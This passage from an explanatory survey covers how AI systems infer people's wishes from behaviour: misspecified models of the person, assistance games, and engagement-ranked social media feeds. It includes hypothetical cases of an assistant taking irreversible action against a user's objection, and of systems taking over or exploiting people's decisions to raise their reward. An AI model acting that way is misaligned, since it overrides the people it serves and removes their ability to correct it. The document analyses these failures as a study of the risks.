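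Shah and colleagues are cautious about the successes. With an exact planning program in place of the neural network, the system earned 98.1% of the possible reward for the perfect walker, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. They conclude that the loss from using an approximate planner is much larger than the gain from learning people's biases. Learning looks somewhat better in their full results, where the same exact program averaged only 71.9% across all the walkers because it did terribly with some of the noisy ones.

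Later work removed much of the loss. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every kind of walker. It also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, even though the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that copied the demonstrator, or assumed it was acting well, made no progress.

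In another test, the demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, in some cases directly opposite the goal. The system still worked out what they wanted, as long as each wrong place corresponded to only one goal. An observer can therefore use known rewards to tell whether a person does what they want or always does the opposite. Once the observer knows which, the person's behaviour is equally informative in either case.

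But the rewards came from a simulator, and in the main experiments the network trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. The method also needs the same kind of behaviour in training and in use. Shah and colleagues make a related assumption, that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. A volunteer's mistakes in a maze may be a poor guide to how the same person behaves at dinner. Treating the goals as known is also a normative assumption. An experimenter who pays volunteers to reach a certain square assumes, reasonably, that they want the money.

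Even a system that correctly separates wishes from mistakes could misuse the result. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person sometimes fails to get what they want, a system built to maximise their reward can score higher by taking over their decisions. If the guest wants to lose weight but sometimes gives in to temptation, the robot scores higher by making it impossible to give in. A system with other aims could also use its knowledge of the weakness. For this reason, Gorman and Armstrong think it is safer to teach a system people's wishes directly than to have it learn their biases and work backwards to their wishes.

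### Asking people

Asking a guest whether they want more food often works, but the theorem still applies because speaking is also behaviour. Christiano's table would include the guest's answer to every possible question. To tell whether "No thanks, I'm full" is true or merely polite, we would still need to know how the guest turns wishes into actions.

The post on regret gives the example of somebody who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if it's the sword and unhappy if it's the iPhone. They may prefer the sword, but they would behave the same way if they simply liked saying "happy" while holding a sword. Assuming that people's expressions of regret are true rules out the second explanation, but not the possibility that the person wants the sword, tries to lie about it and fails.

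Once the system assumes that people's regrets are genuine, more observations can help. Suppose the person could also do something to improve their chance of getting the sword, and did so in many versions of the experiment. Somebody who was bad at lying but good at getting swords would need a more complicated planner than somebody who was sensible about both. Occam's razor, which was no use alone, can therefore help the system infer what the person wants.

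That assumption isn't always right. Someone given the iPhone by a formal but much-loved relative may say they are delighted whatever they think of it. A system needs to know when to trust what people say, and the exceptions are complicated enough to bring back much of the original problem. Another post in the *Normative assumptions* series considers training a system on examples that people have labelled as lies, but those labels are also statements by people, with biases of their own.

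Other people's judgements are another source of evidence. Nearly everyone agrees that it is a mistake to pay more for something after hearing a random high number. Many people would call it partly reasonable for a customer to pay less because the seller was insulting, and they might call it entirely reasonable if the customer knew that the whole exchange would be broadcast. The price can change by the same amount in all three cases, but people judge the change by whether they think its cause ought to matter to the customer.

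People agree on enough of these cases for their judgements to be useful. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. But they also cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In some places, a polite guest declines food at first and expects the host to insist, so the same refusal can express opposite wishes in different homes.

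### Assumptions learned from text

If people share these assumptions, a machine may be able to learn them from what people write. Novels and advice columns often explain what somebody wanted and why they did something else. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, follows instructions and keeps within moral limits fairly well. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett considers whether this shows that giving machines human values is easier than some researchers had thought.

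A language model that reads about the dinner will probably suggest that the guest is full, polite or on a diet. It is unlikely to suggest that the guest hates declining and always does what they hate. This is consistent with the theorem, because the model learned these explanations from text by people who had already separated wishes from mistakes, not from behaviour alone. Learning from text also makes Gorman and Armstrong's impossibly long list less of an obstacle, since nobody has to write it.

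Language models also affect the argument about simplicity, because a system could measure simplicity by how few words it would need to describe the guest to a language model. "On a diet, but hates to disappoint a host" is then a very short description, while its mirror image takes much more explaining. This resembles the programming language in which "0" stands for the true pair, except that nobody had to know the pair in advance. This measure still relies on normative assumptions, but they come from the model's training text.

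They are therefore only as good as that text. If most writers are wrong about what makes people happy, the model will tend to repeat the mistake. If the text comes mainly from places where guests mean it when they decline, the model may misread a guest who declines but expects the host to insist. Even a model that correctly describes what the guest wants won't necessarily act on it, because describing someone's wishes and pursuing them are different behaviours, and developers have to train both.

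## Inferring wishes with a mistaken model of the person

A system that infers wishes from behaviour has to start from some model of how people choose, and no such model is entirely right. Researchers call the mismatch between the model and how people actually choose *misspecification*. It is tolerable if small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred wishes, because each improvement in the model then brings the system closer to what people want. Whether this holds depends on the kind of error and on how one measures the harm.

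### Good predictions from the wrong wish

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that correctly models the goal could get all 100 right, but a small mistake about how the person pursues it can lower its accuracy to below 99%.

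The usual training penalty, −log of the probability the system gave to what the person did, can also favour the wrong system. Suppose the first system gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day. Its penalty is about 0.01 on each of the first 99 days and 4.6 on the last, or 5.6 in total. The second system correctly predicts the change on day 100, but each day it also gives a 6% chance that the person will take the day off, which never happens. It therefore gives what the person does a probability of 94% each day, for a total penalty of 6.2. The first system gets the better score even though it is wrong about the person's wishes, as happened with Shah and colleagues' simulated walkers. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the first system would predict that the person would ignore it and continue the boring task.

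In real life, the details of the work might reveal the goal, since someone revising for an exam studies differently from someone reading for fun. Steinhardt and Evans find this argument reasonable but wouldn't rely on it. They point out that language models built on the tree structure of grammar predicted the next word worse than models that ignored it, although linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite.

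Gaps in a person's knowledge or memory can also mislead a system. If someone keeps resetting their passwords because they forget them, a system whose model of people doesn't include forgetting might infer that they want to keep resetting them.

### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether limiting the error in the model of the person also limits the error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real policy. This divergence is the average extra penalty, on the same −log scale, for predicting the person with the model instead of the true probabilities.

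The first result is discouraging, and applies when actions are continuous, like turning a dial. For any model, any set of recordings and any limit on the model's error, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit but the system infers a badly wrong reward.

In their example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1. An unknown number θ, also between 0 and 1, describes their taste, and they like low settings if θ is near 0 and high settings if it is near 1. The person is Boltzmann-rational, as the system assumes, except for one quirk. If θ is almost 0, they are a billion times as likely as the formula predicts to pick a setting in a tiny region around 1. If that region is a trillionth of the dial wide, they still pick it less than once in a thousand tries, so the system's model is nearly right. But if the only recorded setting is 1, the system infers that θ is about 1,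 while someone who knew about the quirk would conclude that it is about 0.

Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the recordings are. They also give a condition that excludes these cases, called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action more attractive again. Formally, the log of each action's probability has to curve downwards, by at least some constant c, as the numbers that describe the reward change. Then

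average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error of the model

where the model's error is an average over the situations that the person actually meets. With c at 2 and a model error of 0.01, the inferred reward is typically within about 0.1 of the true one. Because the bound is on the squared error, a guarantee ten times as tight takes a model a hundred times as good.

The condition can fail in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where moving up is best if an unknown reward is low or high, but not if it is in between.

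They also bound the model's error for particular biases, though these bounds are loose. Suppose there are five possible actions, rewards are at most 1, and the system assumes a discount rate γ of 0.90 when the person's is 0.89. The bound then allows a model error of about 9, whereas a model that treated the person as choosing completely at random would be off by at most 1.6.

The experiments are more encouraging, because in all of them the error in the inferred reward grew less than in proportion to the error in the model of the person. In three small grids, a simulated walker could head for a goal of unknown value or stop at a waypoint worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some walkers underestimated that chance and others cared too little about the future, but the system assumed they did neither. In the video game Lunar Lander, the system had to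 infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly.

Ten people then played a version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on these flights and tried a range of models, from a nearly perfect pilot to the clone. The closer the model was to the clone, the more accurately the system inferred where the pad was.

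In each test, however, the system had only one number to infer. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward fits the behaviour best, which rules out the ambiguity that caused trouble in the mazes.

### Which wrong assumptions each method tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) allow for that ambiguity. They ask how far a person can depart from the model before the system may infer the wrong reward, even with unlimited observations. The looser of their two standards requires the inferred reward to lead to the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when a system can't find the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

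They examine three common models of the person. The first assumes that people always take the best action, and the second is the Boltzmann formula. The third, *maximum causal entropy*, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour varied.

| Model | Errors that leave the best policy right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | None | None |
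| Boltzmann-rational | Any pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the most common | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The Boltzmann formula does best. It leads to the right policy even for someone whose mistakes follow a quite different pattern, as long as the best action in every situation is the one they take most often. This guarantee doesn't cover habit or temptation, because someone who taps the coffee machine every morning, or goes into the doughnut shop whenever they reach its door, is most often not taking the best action.

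With any of the three models, a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about what each action leads to can make the inferred reward wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out how large this error can be. On their scale, two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 apart if they rank them in reverse. Any mistake in the discount rate, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, which they consider very large.

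The maze with the corridor shows how this can happen. Suppose the walker's γ is 0.90 but the system assumes 0.91. Under that assumption, a reward of 10 for the exit predicts the same behaviour as one that also gives 910 for entering the corridor and −1,000 for leaving it, because 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so the system may infer the second. If the developers later correct γ to 0.90 but keep the inferred reward, each trip in and out of the corridor is worth 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10. Repeating the trip forever is worth about 53, while walking on to the exit is worth 19, so the system never leaves the maze.

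With the smaller bonus from the earlier example, each trip would earn only 0.05 and the system would walk to the exit as usual. The damage comes from the size of the bonus, which the walker's behaviour doesn't limit. A method that prefers small rewards would avoid this failure. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of their negative results, but then somebody has to make sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

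A mistake about the surroundings works the same way. Suppose the system thinks a step on ice ends in a slip 10% of the time. A reward of 100 for staying upright and a penalty of 900 for slipping then average out to zero. If the real risk is 11%, the average becomes a loss of 10 per step, and the system may avoid ice that the walker doesn't mind.

Developers can rarely avoid such mistakes altogether. Skalse and Abate note that studies of how fast people discount the future produce widely differing estimates.

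Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors, because two reward functions can be close together and still rank everything in opposite orders. With β at 1, someone who values tea 0.001 more than coffee picks tea 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite taste picks it 49.975% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness, so even a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. The reversal does little harm in the tea example, since a person who barely prefers tea loses almost nothing by getting coffee. But on Skalse and Abate's scale, it is a complete failure, because the scale ignores how strongly people feel.

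### How irrational behaviour can help

A system that knows what kind of mistakes a person makes can learn more from those mistakes than from perfect behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a grid with a large reward, worth 4, and a small one that may be worth 0 or 1. A rational walker takes a detour around a hole to the large reward in either case, so an observer learns nothing about the small one from the route. A short-sighted walker, who plans only five steps ahead, goes to the small reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. An observer who knows that the walker is short-sighted can therefore infer the small reward's value from the route.

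They found the same effect with a simulated driver that had to merge into a lane and might value speed more or less. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars whatever its wishes were. When it planned three or five steps ahead, it tried to overtake by leaving the road if it valued speed enough. After watching the driver that planned seven steps ahead, the system gave the true set of wishes, out of four possible sets, a probability of about 25% on (geometric) average, no better than a guess. The average rose to 44% with five steps and 50% with three.

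Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated environments. Seven of the eight, including overoptimism and hyperbolic discounting, revealed more about what the person wanted than perfect rationality did, at least when the bias was set to its most informative strength. Even random errors can help, because a Boltzmann-rational person makes worse mistakes less often. The frequency of their errors therefore shows how much better the best option is, whereas someone who always picks the best option shows only which one it is.

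All this depends on the system modelling the agent's kind of irrationality correctly. When the system treated the irrational agents as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In the grid, for example, it would take the short-sighted walker's choice as evidence that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

A model of a person's irrationality doesn't have to be exact to help. In many cases, a system given the kind of irrationality but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks, though they haven't tried this with real people.

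### Someone who is still finding out what they like

All these models assume that people already know what they want. But someone new to films may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, examines what a recommender can infer from such a user's choices. The recommender sees which films the user picks but not how much they enjoy them.

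One of the paper's two models of the user is a *no-regret learner*. Regret is the total enjoyment the user has missed by not always watching their favourite genre. If a thriller is worth 1 to a user who likes thrillers best, and a documentary is worth 0.2, each documentary adds 0.8 to the regret. The user may experiment in any way, as long as the average regret per film falls towards zero. For example, if total regret after T films is at most 2√T, the average is at most 0.2 after 100 films and 0.02 after 10,000.

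For such a user, the recommender can learn to pick the best genre simply by assuming that the user's favourite is the genre they watched last. It then repeats each of the user's choices one film later, so its total loss is at most 1 more than the user's own regret. If the user's taste depends on the situation, such as the day of the week, the recommender repeats the last choice made in that situation, and the extra loss is at most 1 per situation. Copying therefore works here, and it requires no knowledge of why the user likes thrillers or how much.

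As with the dinner guest, the recommender can't learn how strong this user's preferences are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a user who always makes the same choice, such as watching a thriller every night. That user may like only thrillers, or may like every genre equally and have no reason to switch. The user has zero regret and makes the same choices in both cases, so observing them for longer doesn't help. The recommender does well until it runs out of thrillers. Then it can't predict whether the user would like a comedy.

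The other model is a Boltzmann learner, who picks films by the Boltzmann formula using their current estimate of how much they like each genre. These estimates approach the truth over time. This user never entirely stops watching the less-liked genres, so the recommender can infer the rewards from how often they watch each one:

reward of A − reward of B = (1/β) × log(share of A / share of B)

If 80% of the films are thrillers and 10% are comedies, and β is 2, a thriller is worth about 1.04 more than a comedy. The user's early experiments distort these shares, but they matter less as the user watches more films. The paper proves that the average error shrinks as long as the user's estimates improve quickly enough. The error can stay large for a long time if the user rarely watches some genre. The recommender also has to know β.

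Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture but have not proved that a recommender could learn the probability that a Boltzmann-rational user would pick each genre if they already knew their own tastes. The total error would grow only with the square root of the number of films. They make one such conjecture for a single situation and another for many. If they are right, the recommender would also learn the best genre. The result on rewards already gives a weaker guarantee about the best genre, because accurate rewards identify it, but that guarantee too gets worse when the user rarely watches some genre.

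In both models, the user's tastes stay fixed and only their knowledge of those tastes changes. Neither model covers someone who comes to love thrillers by watching a lot of them. The recommender in these models also just observes the user, while a real one affects which films people try.

People's choices while they are still learning can also reveal preferences that their later choices don't. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine two actions that are each equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. Someone who is still learning tends to repeat an action that produced the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other one, so an observer can infer their preference.

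But the system has to model the person as learning. In a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, a system that assumed the learner followed a fixed policy observed 181 attempts and still gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. It did worst on the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

### Staying uncertain about the reward

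Stuart Russell and others have proposed making uncertainty about the reward part of the machine's task. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine starts with a range of possible reward functions, learns from what the person does, and tries to maximize the person's reward. While it is unsure, its best move is often to ask, wait or let the person switch it off.

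This protection weakens as the machine becomes more certain, and a wrong model of the person can make it certain of something false. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a system that assumed rational choices with random errors was very confident that the person didn't care about the task. A system that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident of that. When the person finally did the task, the first system's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, but an assistant could already have acted on the wrong estimate.

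Suppose someone is writing a conference paper, and an assistant can withdraw it. Withdrawing it is worth 1 if the writer doesn't care about the paper and −10 if they do, and asking first subtracts 0.1. The assistant initially considers both cases equally likely. Withdrawing without asking is then worth −4.5 on average, and asking is worth 0.4, so it asks. But suppose that in its model, a writer who cares has a 40% chance of putting off the work on any given day, and one who doesn't has a 90% chance. After six days without any work, it puts the odds at about 130 to 1 that the writer doesn't care. It now values withdrawing at 0.92 and asking at 0.89, so it withdraws the paper without asking.

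The assistant may withdraw the paper even if the writer objects. Suppose the deadline is further off and the writer has put off the work for 12 days, which brings the odds that the writer doesn't care about the paper to about 17,000 to 1. The writer now says that it matters. Under the assistant's model, people answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time, so the objection only lowers the odds to about 890 to 1. The assistant therefore treats the objection as a slip and withdraws the paper.

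Designers can reduce this risk by including procrastination and other known weaknesses in the range of models that the assistant considers. But if they included every conceivable way of turning wishes into actions, the assistant could infer nothing about what the writer wants from the writer's behaviour. A simpler safeguard is a fixed rule that the assistant must ask before doing anything irreversible and must accept the answer, whatever odds it has calculated. That rule works even if the assistant's model of the writer is wrong, but the writer may, on a bad day, tell it to withdraw the paper and regret that by the deadline.

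## Feeds that read wishes from clicks and anger

A mistaken model of how people choose does more harm when a company applies it to millions of people. Social media companies seldom ask users what they want to see. Instead, they record in detail how users click, reply and watch, activity they call *engagement*, and rank posts by how much engagement they expect each to get. Economists call wishes inferred from choices *revealed preferences* and wishes that people report when asked *stated preferences*.

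### From a click to a score

A company first trains a model on past behaviour to predict what a user will do with each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that Twitter used ten such predictions in April 2023. They included the chances that the user would retweet a tweet, reply to it, or linger on it for at least two minutes. Engineers give each prediction a weight and add up the results:

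score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. X, formerly Twitter, has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*).

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. An insulting political post that the user has a 5% chance of liking and a 5% chance of replying to scores 0.05 + 1.35 = 1.40. The feed ranks the insulting post above the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

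All of these predictions may be accurate. The trouble starts when the company treats the behaviour as a measure of what the user wants. Say a user chooses between an enraging post and a calmer one many times, and opens the enraging one 8 times in 10. Under the Boltzmann formula with β at 1,

value of enraging post − value of calm post = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

whatever the user would say on reflection. If the user would, on reflection, value the enraging post 1 unit less than the calm one, the formula would predict that they open it only 27% of the time. Anger could make up the difference by acting as a bonus of 2.39 at the moment of choice. The system can't tell this user from one who really does value the post 1.39 units more, because both open it 8 times in 10.

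Some clicks don't even reflect a passing desire. Gorman and Armstrong describe a field experiment in which people clicked more because they had trouble finding what they wanted. A system built to increase clicks would make that problem worse.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what those people said they wanted. They recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter had picked for each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The user then answered questions about all of these tweets, in random order. The second set provides a baseline, because somebody who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under almost any ranking.

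The figures for political tweets come from an earlier version of the paper with the same title:

| Share of political tweets | Twitter's ranking | Latest first |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Expressed hostility to political opponents | 46% | 38% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 50% | 48% |
| Came from the other side | 16% | 11% |

Political tweets picked by Twitter's ranking also made readers angrier than the latest political tweets did, by 0.37 standard deviations, and left them feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Readers reported more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness, with Twitter's picks. The researchers had expected them to be happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

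For each tweet, the survey also asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred Twitter's picks to the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the latest, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking increased time on the site, so more time didn't mean that people were getting the political tweets they said they wanted.

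Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by how much the user had said they wanted them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the researchers broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet, hostility fell much further and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

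The test had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. With a larger pool, users might have found polite tweets from the other side that they wanted to see. Survey answers are also imperfect evidence, since some people may say they don't want to see an angry tweet because they think they shouldn't want to. But that can't easily explain why the same people preferred Twitter's picks overall while rejecting its political ones.

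### When an argument counts as approval

Replies may explain some of this mismatch, because people often reply to posts they dislike. Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 X users in the United States in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts with 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and asked users how much each value mattered to them. Then they compared the ranking of values in the feeds with the users' own rankings, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

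Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30 on average. The values that X's ranking promoted among those posts conflicted slightly with people's own, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the figure was slightly positive for Republicans and again clearly negative for Democrats.

People's likes and reposts tended to fit their values. Their replies fit much less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but they can still shape a feed that weights them heavily enough. A user who argues with a post may then see more posts like it and argue with those too.

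Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this loop directly, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. Researchers could test it by lowering the weight on replies for some users and checking whether those users' feeds moved closer to their values.

### A user with two sides

Social media companies get most of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, so they have a financial reason to keep people looking at ads, whatever users think of it. But *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that even a company that cared only about its users could misjudge what they want. The paper compares such a company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

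In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive side wants another, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and the probability that it still wants more after any given post is q. Each post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the reflective side has had enough, further posts bring only that cost, but the user can't leave until the impulsive side loses interest. On average,

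posts per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the reflective side wanted and the second covers the extra ones. The reflective side can foresee this, so the user doesn't visit if the benefit would be negative.

With v at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.9, making the posts harder to resist has this effect:

| Pull on the impulsive side (p) | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
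|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A company that saw only the number of posts would think it was doing better and better until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only p, the value that produces the longest visits gives the user no benefit.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and the company finds posts that hold the reflective side's interest for longer, with q at about 0.947, the user again reads 19 posts per visit, but the benefit is 19 instead of 1. Visit length doesn't show which kind of change the company has made.

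A company shouldn't necessarily remove everything that appeals to impulse, because some posts, such as funny ones, may be both hard to resist and worth reading. If v rises along with p, from 2 to almost 3, the benefit climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 at p = 0.68, then falls, reaching zero at p = 0.95. The company needs evidence besides engagement, such as surveys, to find that peak.

The model treats the judgement of the user's reflective side as what the user really wants. This is a normative assumption, much like favouring the walker's lunch plan over her choice at the doughnut shop, and visit lengths can't confirm it either.

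### Experiments with other feeds

If angry posts in a feed only exploit an impulse, people should be no worse off seeing fewer of them. Several research teams have tested this by changing what people see in their feeds.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. After three days of normal use, some people saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or disregard for democratic norms, and others saw more. Seeing fewer of these posts for a week warmed people's feelings towards the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by 2.5. In surveys placed in the feed, people who saw fewer also reported less sadness and less anger, the latter by 5 points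 out of 100, but the effect on emotions had gone by the end of the experiment. The re-ranking did not significantly change how often people liked and shared posts or how much time they spent on X.

A longer experiment used Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and others randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed the latest posts first, and the third reduced the influence of very frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear. The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the latest-first feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. After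 the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed.

A larger study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It tested five new rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. Over six months, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties slightly, by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People also rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse.

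Two of the five rankings produced most of the drop in ratings. One added news stories, and the other replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. Both showed users posts from accounts they didn't follow. A ranking that promoted thoughtful posts and pushed down insults and outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening people's experience. So people may be content with less anger in their feeds, but they don't necessarily welcome other changes that researchers think would be good for them.

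These experiments treated users' wishes as already formed, but a feed can also change the behaviour from which the company later infers those wishes. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched to the ranked feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became somewhat more conservative. They also started to follow more conservative activists. Switching the ranking off did not have the opposite effect, apparently because people kept following the accounts they had found through it.

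Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing or on hostility between the parties, which counts against the idea that the ranked feed was making its users miserable. But their results complicate the Twitter audit. The accounts a person follows may partly reflect what an earlier ranking showed them, so the latest-first feed may not be a pure record of the user's own choices.

### Anger as a distortion and as evidence

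A ranking that counts replies treats a furious reply much like a delighted one. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about machines that serve human preferences, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people's actions don't always show what they want. The Go champion Lee Sedol made moves that guaranteed his defeat by the program AlphaGo, but it would be wrong to infer that he wanted to lose. Russell also discusses actions driven by emotion. Angry or frightened people do things they wouldn't choose when calm, so a machine has to allow for their state of mind before inferring what they want.

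But a machine that discarded everything people did in anger would lose a lot of information. Somebody who writes a furious reply to a post about sewage in a local river probably cares about the river, so the reply is good evidence that they want the sewage to stop, though poor evidence that they want more posts about it. Joy and regret are also informative, since people seldom regret losing something they never wanted.

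An example with invented numbers shows how much anger can add to the evidence that a user doesn't want a post. Suppose a system initially thinks a user is equally likely to welcome a post or hate it. Users reply to 5% of the posts they welcome and 10% of the posts they hate, so a reply makes the odds 2 to 1 that the user hates the post. If 80% of replies to hated posts are angry, but only 5% of replies to welcome posts are, an angry reply raises the odds to 32 to 1. A ranking that only counts replies still moves the post up the feed.

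In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (2018), Wu, Baker, Tenenbaum and Schulz told people about a character who reacted to an outcome, and asked what the character had wanted and expected. People could consistently work out from the reaction what the character wanted, but they could work out what the character had expected only in some conditions, for example when they saw the character's face both before and after the outcome was known. A model based on Bayes' rule closely predicted their answers.

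How much a smile tells us about what a person wants depends on what that person expected. In *Affective Cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) showed people a character who spun a wheel to win one of three prizes. People judged the character's happiness by both the prize and how it compared with what the character could have expected. A system that treated the strength of a smile as a direct measure of how much someone wanted a prize would therefore overestimate the value of pleasant surprises.

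Emotions can also reveal wishes that have nothing to do with prizes. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) uses a television game show in which two players secretly choose to split a jackpot or steal it. A player who wins everything by stealing and then feels guilty evidently cares about something besides the money. The paper's model infers from a player's choice how much the player cares about money, fairness and reputation, then predicts how the player will feel about the result. It matched people's predictions of 20 emotions, including guilt, envy and relief. A version in which players cared only about money could not account for those predictions.

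These studies test how people reason about emotions, and their models can match that reasoning even when it is wrong. Observers in the studies also get a clear account of what happened. On social media, people often exaggerate their anger for an audience, and a system may be unable to determine whether a reply is aimed at the post, its author or the news it reports. An angry reply about the river could come from someone who wants the sewage stopped or from someone who thinks the post is a lie.

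### Learning what people fall for

A system that can tell when anger is driving a person's choices has also learned how to provoke them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated this danger with a program that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Its only goal is that the user watches to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video fits the user's tastes, such as its genre and characters, and five describe tricks that may keep the user watching anyway, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes the video is

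P(finish) = exp(−D − E)

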